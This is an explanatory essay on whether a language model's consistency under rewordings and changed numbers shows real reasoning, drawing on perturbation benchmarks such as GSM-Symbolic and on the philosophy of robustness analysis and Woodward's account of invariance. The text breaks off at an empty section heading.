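# Is invariance under perturbation the right criterion for whether a model is really reasoning?

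## What does it mean to test reasoning by changing the question?

Researchers test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for invariance under perturbation. They take a question that a model answers correctly, change it in a way that should not affect how to solve it, and check whether the model still gets it right. A perturbation is any controlled change to a problem, such as new names, new numbers, an added sentence, or a different encoding. Invariance means staying the same under a stated class of these changes. Many researchers take the outcome to show whether a model reasons or only imitates reasoning, but that conclusion depends heavily on what they mean by the distinction.

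Here is a slightly simplified problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. We can change the problem in two ways. Version A adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is still 190. The remark about size is a distractor, an added statement that should be irrelevant to the answer. Version B leaves out the remark and changes Friday's 44 to 45. The method stays the same, but the answer becomes 45 + 58 + 90 = 193.

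| System | Original (190) | Version A (190) | Version B (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer to the closest stored question | 190 | 190 | 190, wrong |
| Fills in a template learned from similar questions | 190 | 185, wrong | 193 |
| Works it out | 190 | 190 | 193 |

The template in the second row has learned to subtract five when a clause begins "but five of them". Two models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, gave exactly this 185 when Mirzadeh and colleagues tested them. The memoriser does well on version A because it ignores any change, and it fails version B for the same reason. It lacks what researchers call sensitivity, the ability to change the answer correctly when a change to the problem alters the correct answer. Its fault is over-invariance, which means keeping the old answer after such a change. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) pairs the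 two kinds of change. Each problem that the model already solves gets one paraphrase and one variant with a single number slightly changed, on the expectation that a memorising model may repeat the old answer while a reasoning one adapts. Even so, a template-filler that had never learned to subtract would produce the third row of the table perfectly.

A language model works on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far. A program then picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that these probabilities fit a very large body of existing text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions well. Many models write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The two models that answered 185 each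 wrote a chain of thought that shows the mistaken subtraction.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The kiwi problem is adapted from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic with 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. Because GSM8K is public and popular, models' training data may contain its test questions or close variants of them, which is called contamination. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the leaking of test items, which lets a model recite answers, from heavy exposure to questions of the same type. A model that has seen three such problems may have to work out the fourth, whereas a model that has seen ten thousand may complete the next one by something like habit.

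Even without a leak, a model can score higher by using a shortcut, which is a way of getting the tested items right without using what makes the answers right. Nwadike and colleagues discuss a multiple-choice item in which Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the correct option is "populated areas". A model can pick that option just by associating "people" with "populated".

### The criterion, stated strictly

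In its strict form the criterion says that a system reasons about a class of problems *only if* its answers stay correct under every change that preserves the problem's structure. A stronger form puts "if and only if" in place of "only if". In symbols, let C be the class of problems, T the set of structure-preserving changes, M(x) the system's answer to problem x, and a(x) the correct answer. The system passes when

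M(t(x)) = a(t(x)) for every x in C and every t in T.

Correctness stays the same, but the answer may change, as it does in version B. The "only if" half is the claim that passing is necessary for reasoning, so anything that reasons will pass, while the other half is the claim that passing is sufficient, so anything that passes is reasoning. A person can hold either claim without the other.

Much depends on T. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), a study of how rewording helps models solve problems, gives unusually explicit conditions for a legal rewrite. The rewrite must keep the entities, quantities, relations, assumptions, constraints and goal, as well as the set of correct answers and their format. The rewriter must not use the answer or add intermediate results that would take solving to obtain. The route to the solution may change. Version B changes a quantity, so it does not meet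 these conditions. It is an isomorphic problem, one with the same logical structure and different values. GSM-Symbolic consists largely of such problems, so a system could be invariant under every legal rewrite and still fail there, perhaps because of bad arithmetic.

Consistency also differs from correctness. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) defines consistency formally. It treats the model as a function κ that maps a context x to a probability distribution over the next token. The model is approximately invariant under a set of logic-preserving transformations if, for every t in the set, κ(·|x) and κ(·|t(x)) differ by at most some small ε in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. A model that gives the wrong answer, 185, to every wording of the kiwi problem can satisfy this with ε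 = 0. Højer therefore adds a second condition, inferential invariance, which requires that where y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens, the model gives y a probability of at least 1 − δ and still does so under the transformations. A criterion for reasoning needs something like both conditions.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 350 families of reworded questions. Its main finding is that models answer single questions correctly but contradict themselves across a family. Turning on the reasoning mode of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, raised its consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. The "system" in the criterion therefore has to include the model's settings, because the same model can give quite different results under different settings.

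Requiring a model to get every wording right is stricter than measuring its average accuracy. A model that gets each of four wordings right nine times in ten, independently, gets all four right only about two times in three. *InvariantBench* (Wasi, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms each, reports both accuracy and full consistency across the forms. Rewording lowered strong models' accuracy by only 1 to 5%, yet full consistency stayed below 5% for most models, compared with more than 48% for the best systems and more than 98% for people. A claim that a model "fails" therefore needs to specify which measure it uses.

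Some inconsistency is also noise, because a model that picks tokens at random may answer the same question differently on two runs. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this noise separately in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*. They rewrote the rules in logic puzzles using standard equivalences, such as turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q", and found that between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers flipped, roughly 20 points more than when they reran the original questions. That margin is hard to attribute to chance, but part of it may arise because the rewrites are harder to read. To address this, Liu and colleagues compared rewritten versions with one another. Their Qwen model's answers still differed on 18 to 19% of items, with a noise level of 2.6%.

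### Who holds it, and how strongly

People who appeal to invariance may be making any of three claims. The first is that invariance is a constitutive criterion, meaning that it defines reasoning and is therefore necessary and sufficient for it. The second is that invariance is an evidential criterion, meaning that the result of testing for it raises or lowers the probability that a system reasons. The third is an engineering claim that invariance is worth having in a product, however the system works inside.

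The constitutive claim is uncommon in print. Bhatt (2025), in *Bhatt Conjectures*, makes it outright. A system reasons with respect to a problem class, on this definition, if and only if two conditions hold:

- R1: it produces a correct solution from any logically equivalent representation of the premises.
- R2: its probability of success stays high when the surface form of the problem lies outside its training distribution, meaning that no isomorphic instance or worked demonstration appeared in training.

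Bhatt calls the definition a tautology, true by construction, so the only open question is which systems meet it. But Bhatt also calls the benchmark "necessary-but-not-sufficient" in the paper's title and repeats in the conclusion that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for reasoning, which contradicts the definition's "if and only if". Bhatt could be read charitably as defining a technical sense of "reasoning" and acknowledging in the title that human reasoning involves more, but then the definition is no longer a claim about what constitutes reasoning itself.

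A worse problem with R1 is that nobody meets it if it is taken literally. Any premise can be restated in an equivalent form that is arbitrarily long. Oliver's 44 kiwis could be given as the result of a ten-page sum, and a child who got lost partway through would count as not reasoning even about the original problem. R1 needs a limit on how difficult the restatement can be, but it has none. Bhatt concedes that testing across all equivalent representations is an unsolved problem. The paper also lists as a corollary that accuracy should hold up as a puzzle grows, for example when discs are added to the Tower of Hanoi. This does not follow from R1, because a bigger puzzle is not an equivalent representation of a smaller one, so it would need a separate argument.

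Recent benchmark papers mostly describe invariance as evidence of reasoning, though some do so more strongly than others. Liu and colleagues call consistency across logically equivalent inputs a "key indicator" of understanding. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, call invariance to surface changes a "critical attribute of robust reasoning", and Wasi and colleagues call it "a fundamental property of reasoning". *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) more cautiously presents perturbation as a way to help assess whether success on a benchmark reflects reasoning or superficial cues. The Golikov and Wasi papers both add that a model that truly understood *should* be stable. This is the necessity claim, and it allows us to infer from a model's failure that it lacks understanding. Mirzadeh and colleagues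 make this kind of inference when they hypothesise, from falling scores on altered problems, that the models of 2024 could not reason logically.

A little probability makes the evidential reading exact and shows how the two halves of the strict criterion fit into it. By Bayes' rule, when a system passes, the odds that it reasons get multiplied by

P(pass | reasons) / P(pass | does not reason).

When a model fails the test, the odds that it reasons are multiplied by the probability that a reasoner fails divided by the probability that a non-reasoner fails. If invariance is necessary for reasoning, no reasoner fails, and if it is sufficient, no non-reasoner passes. A test that falls short of these standards may still be useful. Suppose nine in ten reasoners would pass, and so would three in ten non-reasoners. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability that the model reasons to 75%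 and a fail lowers it to 12.5%. If invariance were both necessary and sufficient, those figures would be 100% and 0%. The true rates for any actual test are an empirical matter, and quoting an accuracy figure does not settle them.

The engineering reading does not require these rates. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) rewords 19 multi-step science and mathematics problems and reports, for each model, the share of rewordings that change its score by less than 0.05. Each model gets one attempt per wording because that is what a user would get. A company can care about this share without having a view on what reasoning is.

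Liu and colleagues go further and train for invariance. Their method converts each puzzle into a decision diagram, a branching graph of true-or-false choices, built so that logically equivalent puzzles over the same facts yield the same graph. The model then receives an encoding of the graph alongside the text, which makes its answers more consistent. This is good engineering, but part of the invariance comes from the procedure that draws the diagram, before the model has done anything, so it is harder to tell how much the model itself contributes.

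### What reasoning might be, apart from the test

If passing is evidence of reasoning, we need a definition of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the process by which an agent, human or machine, uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They require novelty to exclude reciting a solution or copying steps seen before. The definition therefore depends on the system's history as well as its process. The same answer of 190, with the same working, can be reasoning in one system and recall in another that met the problem in training. The definition leaves open how novel version B is for a system that has seen thousands of sums like it.

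Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more exactly, as a search through intermediate states in which each step depends on the result of the last and the system stops when a state meets the goal. Both the choice of steps and their number vary with the problem. They rank two other ways of getting answers right below reasoning, and describe both partly by the changes to a question under which they still work. Memorisation typically works only under small changes of surface form. "Comprehension", by which they mean learned association, also works under paraphrase and minor perturbation. By these definitions, a model can pass a paraphrase test without reasoning, so they want evaluators to examine the intermediate steps.

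An older tradition looks to symbols. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon describe a physical symbol system as a machine that creates, modifies and destroys expressions built out of symbols. They hypothesize that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Golikov and colleagues credit them with the view that reasoning is the manipulation of symbols to get from premises to conclusions. Newell and Simon also measure a system's intelligence by its ability to reach its ends despite variations and difficulties in the task, which is close in spirit to a perturbation test. But they distinguish this measure from the mechanism, and present the link between the two as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. They also point out that one can open up a program and look inside.

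In *What is AI reasoning?*, Lawrence and Maasch (2026) update the rule-based view. They hold that reasoning is a process of applying rules exactly, and that a system may have learned those rules from data. On this account, a system can apply its rules exactly even if it chose the wrong ones or failed to reach its goal. If it misread 58 as 53 and then added without error, its reasoning would count as valid even though its answer was wrong.

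The philosopher Paul Boghossian sets a stricter standard for inference. *What is inference?* (2012) proposes the Taking Condition: to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. For example, someone wakes, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. One thought causing another is not enough. In a habitual depressive, "I am having so much fun" may regularly set off "yet there is so much suffering in the world", but the person has not inferred the second thought from the first.

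This account contains perhaps the best reason to expect invariance from a reasoner. Someone who can draw the conclusion about wet streets can also draw one of the same form about Malament-Hogarth space-times, while knowing almost nothing about them. Boghossian finds this hard to explain unless the person has accepted one general rule, modus ponens, which applies to any subject. If so, changing the names and the topic ought to make little difference. Yet Boghossian denies that following a rule is a disposition to conform to it, because the rule someone follows is supposed to explain the disposition, and a disposition cannot explain itself. Passing every variant of a problem displays such a disposition, so on this view it can be at most a symptom of following the rule.

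McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that the condition is too demanding, because a thinker needs the concept of support to represent premises as supporting a conclusion, and small children and animals seem to reason without it. Boghossian recognized this difficulty, and gives the example of a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees a bicycle left against a tree and works out that his friend must be behind the hedge. The objection has force, since an account of reasoning that excludes the boy is probably wrong. McHugh and Way allow that a reasoner may need to *treat* the premises as supporting the conclusion, which is less demanding. *Inferential transitions*, a later paper in the same debate, locates the core of inference in transitions between mental representations guided by rules built into a system's architecture. A machine might meet that requirement without having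 any concept of support.

Answers alone could satisfy only one of these conditions, Bhatt's R1. R2 and the novelty clause in GSM-Symbolic depend on the training data, which outsiders seldom see. The rest concern what happens between question and answer, such as a search, an exact application of rules, or a conclusion drawn because of its premises. For anyone who holds one of those views, "it passes, therefore it reasons" is a hypothesis that only reasoning can produce a given pattern of answers, and a single mechanism that produces the pattern without reasoning would refute it.

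## When is a result that survives many variations better supported?

A model can answer one altered question correctly by luck, so researchers usually try many alterations and count how often the answer stays correct. They assume that a result is more credible the more variations it survives. Philosophers of science have debated this assumption since the 1960s, mostly in the context of ecology and physics. They call the practice robustness analysis, which means checking whether a result holds across several models, methods or assumptions, and treating agreement as support.

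### Levins and the predator-prey models

The population biologist Richard Levins argued for robustness analysis in 1966. Biologists know that their mathematical models of populations contain false simplifications, so they often cannot tell whether a result depends on the important part of a model or on the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models of the same system that share one biological assumption and simplify the rest differently. If they all lead to similar results, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. Levins called such a result a robust theorem.

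The usual example is the Volterra principle, which concerns a predator species and its prey. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. The simplest model, due to Lotka and Volterra, is

dV/dt = rV − aVP
dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate, a is the rate at which predators attack, b is how efficiently predators turn eaten prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. Both populations stay constant when the prey population is V = m/(ab) and the predator population is P = r/a. If r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, that gives, say, 10 thousand prey and 10 thousand predators. Suppose a farmer sprays a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.25. The prey's growth rate falls to 0.75 and the predators' death rate rises to 0.75, so the new balance is 15 thousand prey and 7.5 thousand predators, which means there are more prey than before even though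 the poison kills them too.

This surprising result might be a product of the model's false assumptions. One of them is that prey without predators would multiply forever. We can instead let the prey's growth slow as V approaches a limit of 100, which changes the first term to rV(1 − V/100). The populations then balance at 10 prey and 9 predators without the poison, and at 15 prey and 6 predators with it. These numbers differ from the first model's, but the poison still increases the prey and reduces the predators. Both models assume that more predators mean fewer prey and that more prey mean more predators, which ecologists call negative coupling.

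Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) turned Levins's idea into a procedure. A modeller checks whether several models give the same result R, looks for an assumption C that they share, and states a robust theorem of the form "other things being equal, if C then R". The modeller then looks for conditions that break the link. For example, a poison that kills only prey leaves the first model with 10 prey and 7.5 predators, so the prey no longer gain. A result is therefore robust only over a stated range of changes, and the same is true of a language model's answers.

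Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to anything that people can detect or derive in more than one way. The argument is probabilistic. If each step in a derivation independently has a probability p of going wrong, a derivation of m steps is sound with probability (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.05 and twenty steps, that is 36%. But if n independent routes lead to the same conclusion, and each fails with probability p, they all fail with probability p^n. If three independent routes each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

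Wimsatt also drew on the psychologist Donald Campbell to argue against defining a quantity by a single way of measuring it. If we had only one way to measure a quantity, we could not independently test any statement about its value. Bhatt's definition of reasoning as invariance is open to the same objection. If reasoning is defined as passing the invariance test, no other evidence could show that a pass was misleading.

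### The independence problem

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If we know that one of the models is true, and all of them imply R, then R is true. But if we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement does not establish R. Levins's modellers seem to know that all their models are false, since by his own account every model contains falsehoods.

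They also doubted that the models could be independent. If one model implies R, the assumption it shares with the others may be the reason, which makes the others more likely to imply R too. The models are not even logically independent, since one that assumes random mating, for instance, contradicts one that assumes like mates with like.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that useful models are partly true and partly false, and that the problem is to find out what follows from the true part. Let C be the core that all the models share, V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that differ, and R the result. If C implies R when combined with each V, then C together with "V₁ or V₂ or ..." implies R. If the V's cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so C alone implies R. In practice the list of V's is incomplete, so Levins claims only that a wider range of V's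 gives us more confidence that C usually implies R.

None of this shows that C is true. Levins relies on observation for that, both to guide the choice of the core and later to test its predictions. Weisberg similarly replies that robustness analysis identifies the theorem "if C then R", and that the theorem is supported by the evidence that originally justified using this kind of mathematics to model populations. Modellers can use robustness analysis to find where a result comes from, but they need other evidence to show that it holds in nature. This seems right, but Weisberg thereby concedes much of what Orzack and Sober wanted.

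It also leaves independence unexplained, a complaint Bycroft (2010) made about both replies in *Going Outside the Model*. James Justus, in *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* (2012), also doubted that robustness confirms what a model concludes. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argued more fully against the intuition that so much agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the conclusion were false. The intuition works for bathroom scales. If several scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because weight causes the readings. But a real population of fish does not cause an equation to have a particular solution. So the truth of R in nature does not, on its own, explain why several models with false assumptions all imply it.

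Harris also showed why the models' results are not independent even given that R is true. Someone who knows that the person weighs 300 pounds learns nothing about the second scale's reading from the first. But someone who knows only that poison helps prey in nature, and then learns that one model with negative coupling implies this, will expect the next model with negative coupling to imply it too. Lehtinen responds in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that we would expect this only if the first derivation had already made us more confident that negative coupling is responsible for R, which is the gain in confidence that defenders of robustness wanted.

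Lehtinen also reports a newer objection from McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025). They argue that whether a set of assumptions implies R is a question of logic, so an ideally rational person would already know the answer and would learn nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen replies that actual modellers are not ideally rational and do learn from derivations.

This objection doesn't apply to experiments, because nobody can work out their results by logic alone. But experiments still need some kind of independence. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, in samples fixed in several ways, and apparently in stained living cells. Biochemists also purified it. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts of sample preparation.

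Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use this case to separate two senses of independence. Pieces of evidence may come from different materials, instruments or theories, or they may be probabilistically independent once we suppose the hypothesis true or false. Stegenga and Menon show that the first kind of independence is not enough, though many philosophers had assumed it was. The second kind affects how strongly the results together support the hypothesis. Suppose each of two results is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Together they multiply the odds on the hypothesis by nine if they are independent in the second sense, but by only three if the first result guaranteed the second.

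### What a new variation has to do

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues instead that a new variation helps when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier variations could not. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that the pollen's unusual shape was the cause, but he found the same motion in pollen of other shapes. To test whether the motion came from a vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the best remaining explanation was that invisible molecules in the liquid were hitting the particles.

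None of these experiments was strongly independent of the others, and most differed from an earlier one in only one way. Seeing pollen from one species move makes it much more likely that pollen from the next will move, so after several species, testing another adds very little evidence. Testing minerals added more because the vital-force hypothesis predicted that they would stay still.

In Schupbach's analysis, a new test discriminates between a favoured explanation H and a rival H′, both of which explain the results so far, if H makes a positive result nearly certain and H′ makes it nearly impossible. Suppose H and H′ cannot both be true, and H′ currently has probability q. It follows that a positive result multiplies the probability of H by at least about 1/(1 − q). Ruling out a rival with a probability of 40% would raise H from 50% to about 83%, whereas ruling out one with a probability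 of 1% would raise it only to about 50.5%. A test therefore supports H more when the rival it eliminates is plausible, however small the change to the experiment.

Rival explanations can also be compatible. Molecules and a vital force could both be moving the pollen. Schupbach still counts them as competitors, because once we accept one, the motion gives us no further reason to accept the other. This matters for language models because the same model may work out some problems and match others to familiar patterns.

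Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, agrees that Schupbach's account fits Brown's experiments but argues that it fails for many comparisons between scientific models. In two of Harris's examples, a detective questions people about a murder. In one room, everyone has agreed in advance to give the same answer, so the detective learns nothing after hearing the first person. In another, exactly one person saw the murder, but the detective does not know who. As more people independently name the same suspect, the detective should become more confident, because the witness is more likely to be among them. Schupbach's account misses this support, since the detective cannot explain the agreement by supposing that everyone saw the crime. So agreement can count as evidence by ruling out rival explanations, but probably in other ways too.

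### Which kind of robustness perturbation tests measure

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for several things. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that arguments which support one kind of robustness often do not carry over to another. Woodward's four main kinds are roughly these:

- Inferential robustness: analysts reach the same conclusion from one body of data under different assumptions about how to analyse it.
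- Derivational robustness: modellers derive the same result from different sets of assumptions, as with the Volterra principle.
- Measurement robustness: different procedures give the same value for one quantity. The physicist Jean Perrin, for example, argued for the existence of atoms from the agreement of thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number.
- Causal robustness: a relation between cause and effect continues to hold when background conditions change.

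In *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward also calls the last of these invariance, a notion that is central to his theory of explanation.

Levins kept the ecological system fixed and varied the models of it. In a perturbation test, the language model is itself the system under study, and researchers keep it fixed while they vary the problem. Two of the objections above therefore do not apply here. Nobody can deduce in advance what a large language model will answer, so each answer is a new observation. The answers are also events in the actual world, so a hypothesis about how the model works can explain them directly, as molecules explained the movement of the pollen.

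A test of this kind most directly measures causal robustness, which is whether the relation between a problem's content and the model's answer holds when the wording, names or numbers change. Correct answers to a thousand representative rewordings are good evidence that the model will answer the next one correctly.

To conclude that the model *reasons*, researchers have to treat the variants more like Perrin's thirteen measurements, as separate ways to detect a hidden property of the model, and that requires a further argument. Perrin's methods relied on different physical processes, so a single fault was unlikely to affect them all. But a thousand rewordings all go through the same language model, so one pattern learned in training could produce every answer.

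In Levins's algebra, the names and numbers in a perturbation test are the V's, and the core C is everything about the model that stays fixed. If the answers stay correct when we change the names, we can conclude that the particular names were not responsible. But C contains whatever templates the model has learned as well as any general procedure, so we cannot tell from the agreement which of them produced the answers.

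### Why the number of variants can mislead

Suppose for simplicity that a model that gets the kiwi problem right does so in exactly one of three ways: it applies a general procedure, it has memorised particular items, or it fills in a template. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/3. We then change Oliver's name to Amina. Suppose the model would still answer correctly with probability 0.95 if it applies a general procedure, 0.2 if it has memorised items, and 0.95 if it fills in a template. These numbers are illustrative, but their order is plausible because a template with a slot for the name works with any name.

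The three explanations start with equal probabilities, so after a pass, Bayes' rule gives the general procedure a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.2 + 0.95), or about 0.45. Template matching also has a probability of about 0.45, and memorisation drops to about 0.10.

We could now test the model with a second name, and then a third. If it keeps passing, and the results are independent given each hypothesis, the probability of memorisation soon becomes negligible. But a model that uses the general procedure is as likely to pass each test as one that matches templates, so the ratio between the probabilities of those two hypotheses stays at one to one. The probability of the general procedure therefore never exceeds 0.5, however many name changes the model passes.

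Suppose we make a structural change, which alters the steps the solution needs, instead of changing the name again. For example, Oliver gives away half of Friday's kiwis and the question asks how many are left. The correct answer is now 168, but a template that adds up the three days still gives 190. We assume that the general procedure passes with probability 0.85, since the problem is a little harder, and that the other two pass with probability 0.2. A single pass then raises the probability of the general procedure from 0.45 to about 0.78.

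| Tests passed | General procedure | Memorised items | Template matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One name change | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Ten name changes | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| One name change and one structural change | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Two tests of different kinds thus give more support than ten of the same kind, even though the model was less certain to pass the structural one. This calculation illustrates Schupbach's point. The first name change was useful because memorisation was still a serious rival explanation. After that, the main rival was template matching, and passing another name change could not count against it.

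A model that fails the first name change has probably memorised the item (probability 0.89). If a model passes the name change but fails the structural one, template matching becomes the most likely explanation, at about 0.72, and the probability that the model uses the general procedure is only 0.13.

The example also shows why a test has no fixed rate of false passes. Half of the systems that lack the general procedure memorise and half match templates, so on average they have about a 58% chance of passing a first name change. Among those that pass, the chance of passing a second is 82%, and among those that pass both, the chance of passing a third is 92%. The rate rises because most of the memorisers fail early, leaving mostly template matchers, which are good at name changes. A researcher who measured the false-pass rate once and applied it to every variant would greatly overstate the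 evidence.

Even the rapid fall in the probability of memorisation depends on the results being independent. The figure of 0.2 could mean that a memoriser has a one-in-five chance of passing each new name change. But it could also mean that one memoriser in five saw many renamed versions during training and will pass every name change we try. In that case, further name changes would not bring the probability of memorisation below 0.10. Those models' repeated passes are like the answers from Harris's first room, where everyone had agreed on what to say.

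Researchers should therefore group variants by the rival explanation each group can rule out, and give little weight to the total number of variants. Fifty new names and fifty new sets of numbers may both test for memorised answers while leaving the same template unchanged. Extra variants give a better estimate of how often the model succeeds, but a more accurate pass rate on name changes cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same rate.

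A variant's value as evidence depends on which mistakes we think the model might be making, not on how much text changes. A template may handle a complete rewrite of the kiwi story exactly as it handled the original, whereas the short remark about five small kiwis exposed a template that subtracts them. The same remark would not expose a template that ignores sizes.

All of these figures also depend on having listed the right rival hypotheses. Suppose we add a fourth, that the model has a library of templates large enough to cover our structural changes too. It starts with a probability of 0.1, the other three start with 0.3 each, and it passes every test as often as the general procedure does. The probability of the general procedure then cannot exceed 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75, until someone finds a change that the library does not cover.

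## What does invariance under intervention require?

Changing the names in a problem a thousand times may not help testers tell whether a model is using a general procedure or a template, so they need a principle for choosing what to change. The philosopher James Woodward developed one to account for how biologists and economists explain things with generalisations that have exceptions and hold only in some places. He argues that a generalisation can explain if it would still hold when something changes the cause it mentions.

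### How a spring's stretch explains its pull

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, uses the example of a spring. Let X be how far someone has stretched it and Y the force with which it pulls back. Up to a point, Hooke's law relates them:

Y = kX

If the spring's stiffness, k, is 200 newtons per metre, a stretch of 5 centimetres gives a force of 10 newtons. We can explain that force by citing the stretch and the law, because we can also use the law to work out that the force would have been 20 newtons at 10 centimetres, or 4 newtons at 2 centimetres. On this view, explaining something means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

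Invariance under intervention requires more than prediction. Men who regularly take birth control pills never get pregnant, so if Mr Jones takes them, we can predict that he won't. But the pills don't explain why, since he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, borrows this example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon to show that we can derive a fact from a generalisation that has no exceptions and still not know what the fact depends on.

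"What if" is ambiguous, though. Suppose a fall in air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings. There is a sense in which, if the barometer were falling, a storm would be on its way. But if someone nails the needle to "low", no storm follows. Woodward's theory concerns changes like nailing the needle, which he calls interventions. An intervention on X, made to find out whether X causes Y, must meet roughly these conditions:

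- It changes X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
- It affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
- It is not correlated with other causes of Y, except those on the route through X.
- The generalisation under test predicts that Y will change as a result.

A drug trial can easily break these rules. If the healthier patients get the drug, the treatment is correlated with another cause of recovery. If patients know they are getting it, their hopes may help them recover regardless of what the drug does. The definition mentions causes, but we can check these conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y, so it is not viciously circular. A natural event can also be an intervention if it has the right causal properties, so no experimenter is required.

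For Woodward, a generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables in it. Each new stretch of a spring changes the force, but the relation Y = kX still holds. People who test language models usually mean instead that the model's answer stays the same.

### Stability is cheaper than invariance

Almost any generalisation will survive some changes. Woodward imagines that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day in 1999 were dimes. This would still have been true if Mars had been in a different position, China had had a different leader, or the weather in Paris had been worse. But a penny does not become a dime when someone puts it in Clinton's pocket. The generalisation survives many background changes but fails when someone intervenes on the variable it mentions, which is whether a coin is in the pocket.

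Even a regularity that holds throughout the universe can fail in this way. Every region of space contains background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If we could alter the radiation in one region, the others would not change, because each region's radiation comes from conditions in the early universe, not from the other regions. Woodward concludes that we cannot explain one region's temperature by citing the regularity.

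He sometimes uses "invariance" for both kinds of robustness, as Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) point out in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*. They use "stability" for whether a generalisation holds when factors outside it vary, and distinguish this from invariance under interventions on the generalisation's own independent variables. Painting a spring or moving it to another room would test stability, while testing invariance requires stretching it.

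### Two tests for a language model

Let A be a model's answer to a problem. Let S be everything in the problem that fixes the correct answer, which means its logical structure together with its quantities. Let F be its surface form: the names, the wording and the layout. If a(S) is the correct answer, the hypothesis that the model answers from structure alone is

A = a(S), whatever F is.

In the surface test, we change F and hold S at s, and the hypothesis predicts that A stays at a(s). In the structure test, we change S from s to s′, and the hypothesis predicts that A changes from a(s) to a(s′). In the kiwi problem, renaming Oliver is a surface test, and changing the number of kiwis he picks on Friday is a structure test.

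In this hypothesis F is a background condition, like the paint on the spring, so the surface test measures stability. Only the structure test measures invariance under interventions that change the outcome. Changing F is still an intervention with respect to the rival hypothesis that F influences A, and failing the surface test is evidence for that hypothesis. But passing shows only that F made no difference, and the model might have ignored S as well, as a memoriser does.

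Many perturbation tests stop there. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) varies the language of 130 problems while keeping their numerical structure and answers fixed. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same problem as a story, an equation in words and an equation in symbols, and finds that five current models often get one version right and another wrong. Those failures count against the hypothesis that structure alone determines the answer. We would have learned much less if the models had passed. GSM-Symbolic also changes the numbers, so it intervenes on part of S.

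A model could pass both tests separately and still fail when the wording and the numbers change together. For example, it might have memorised that the kiwi story with 44 on Friday comes to 190, and recognise that story in any wording. It might also have a template that handles new numbers, but only in the original wording.

| | 44 on Friday (correct: 190) | 45 on Friday (correct: 193) |
|---|---|---|
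| Original wording | 190, from memory or the template | 193, from the template |
| New wording | 190, from memory | Neither habit applies |

This model passes the surface test with the original numbers and the structure test with the original wording. It fails only when the wording and the numbers both change. The hypothesis covers all four cells of the table, so a tester has to try that combination too.

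### When does invariance guarantee that the cause is right?

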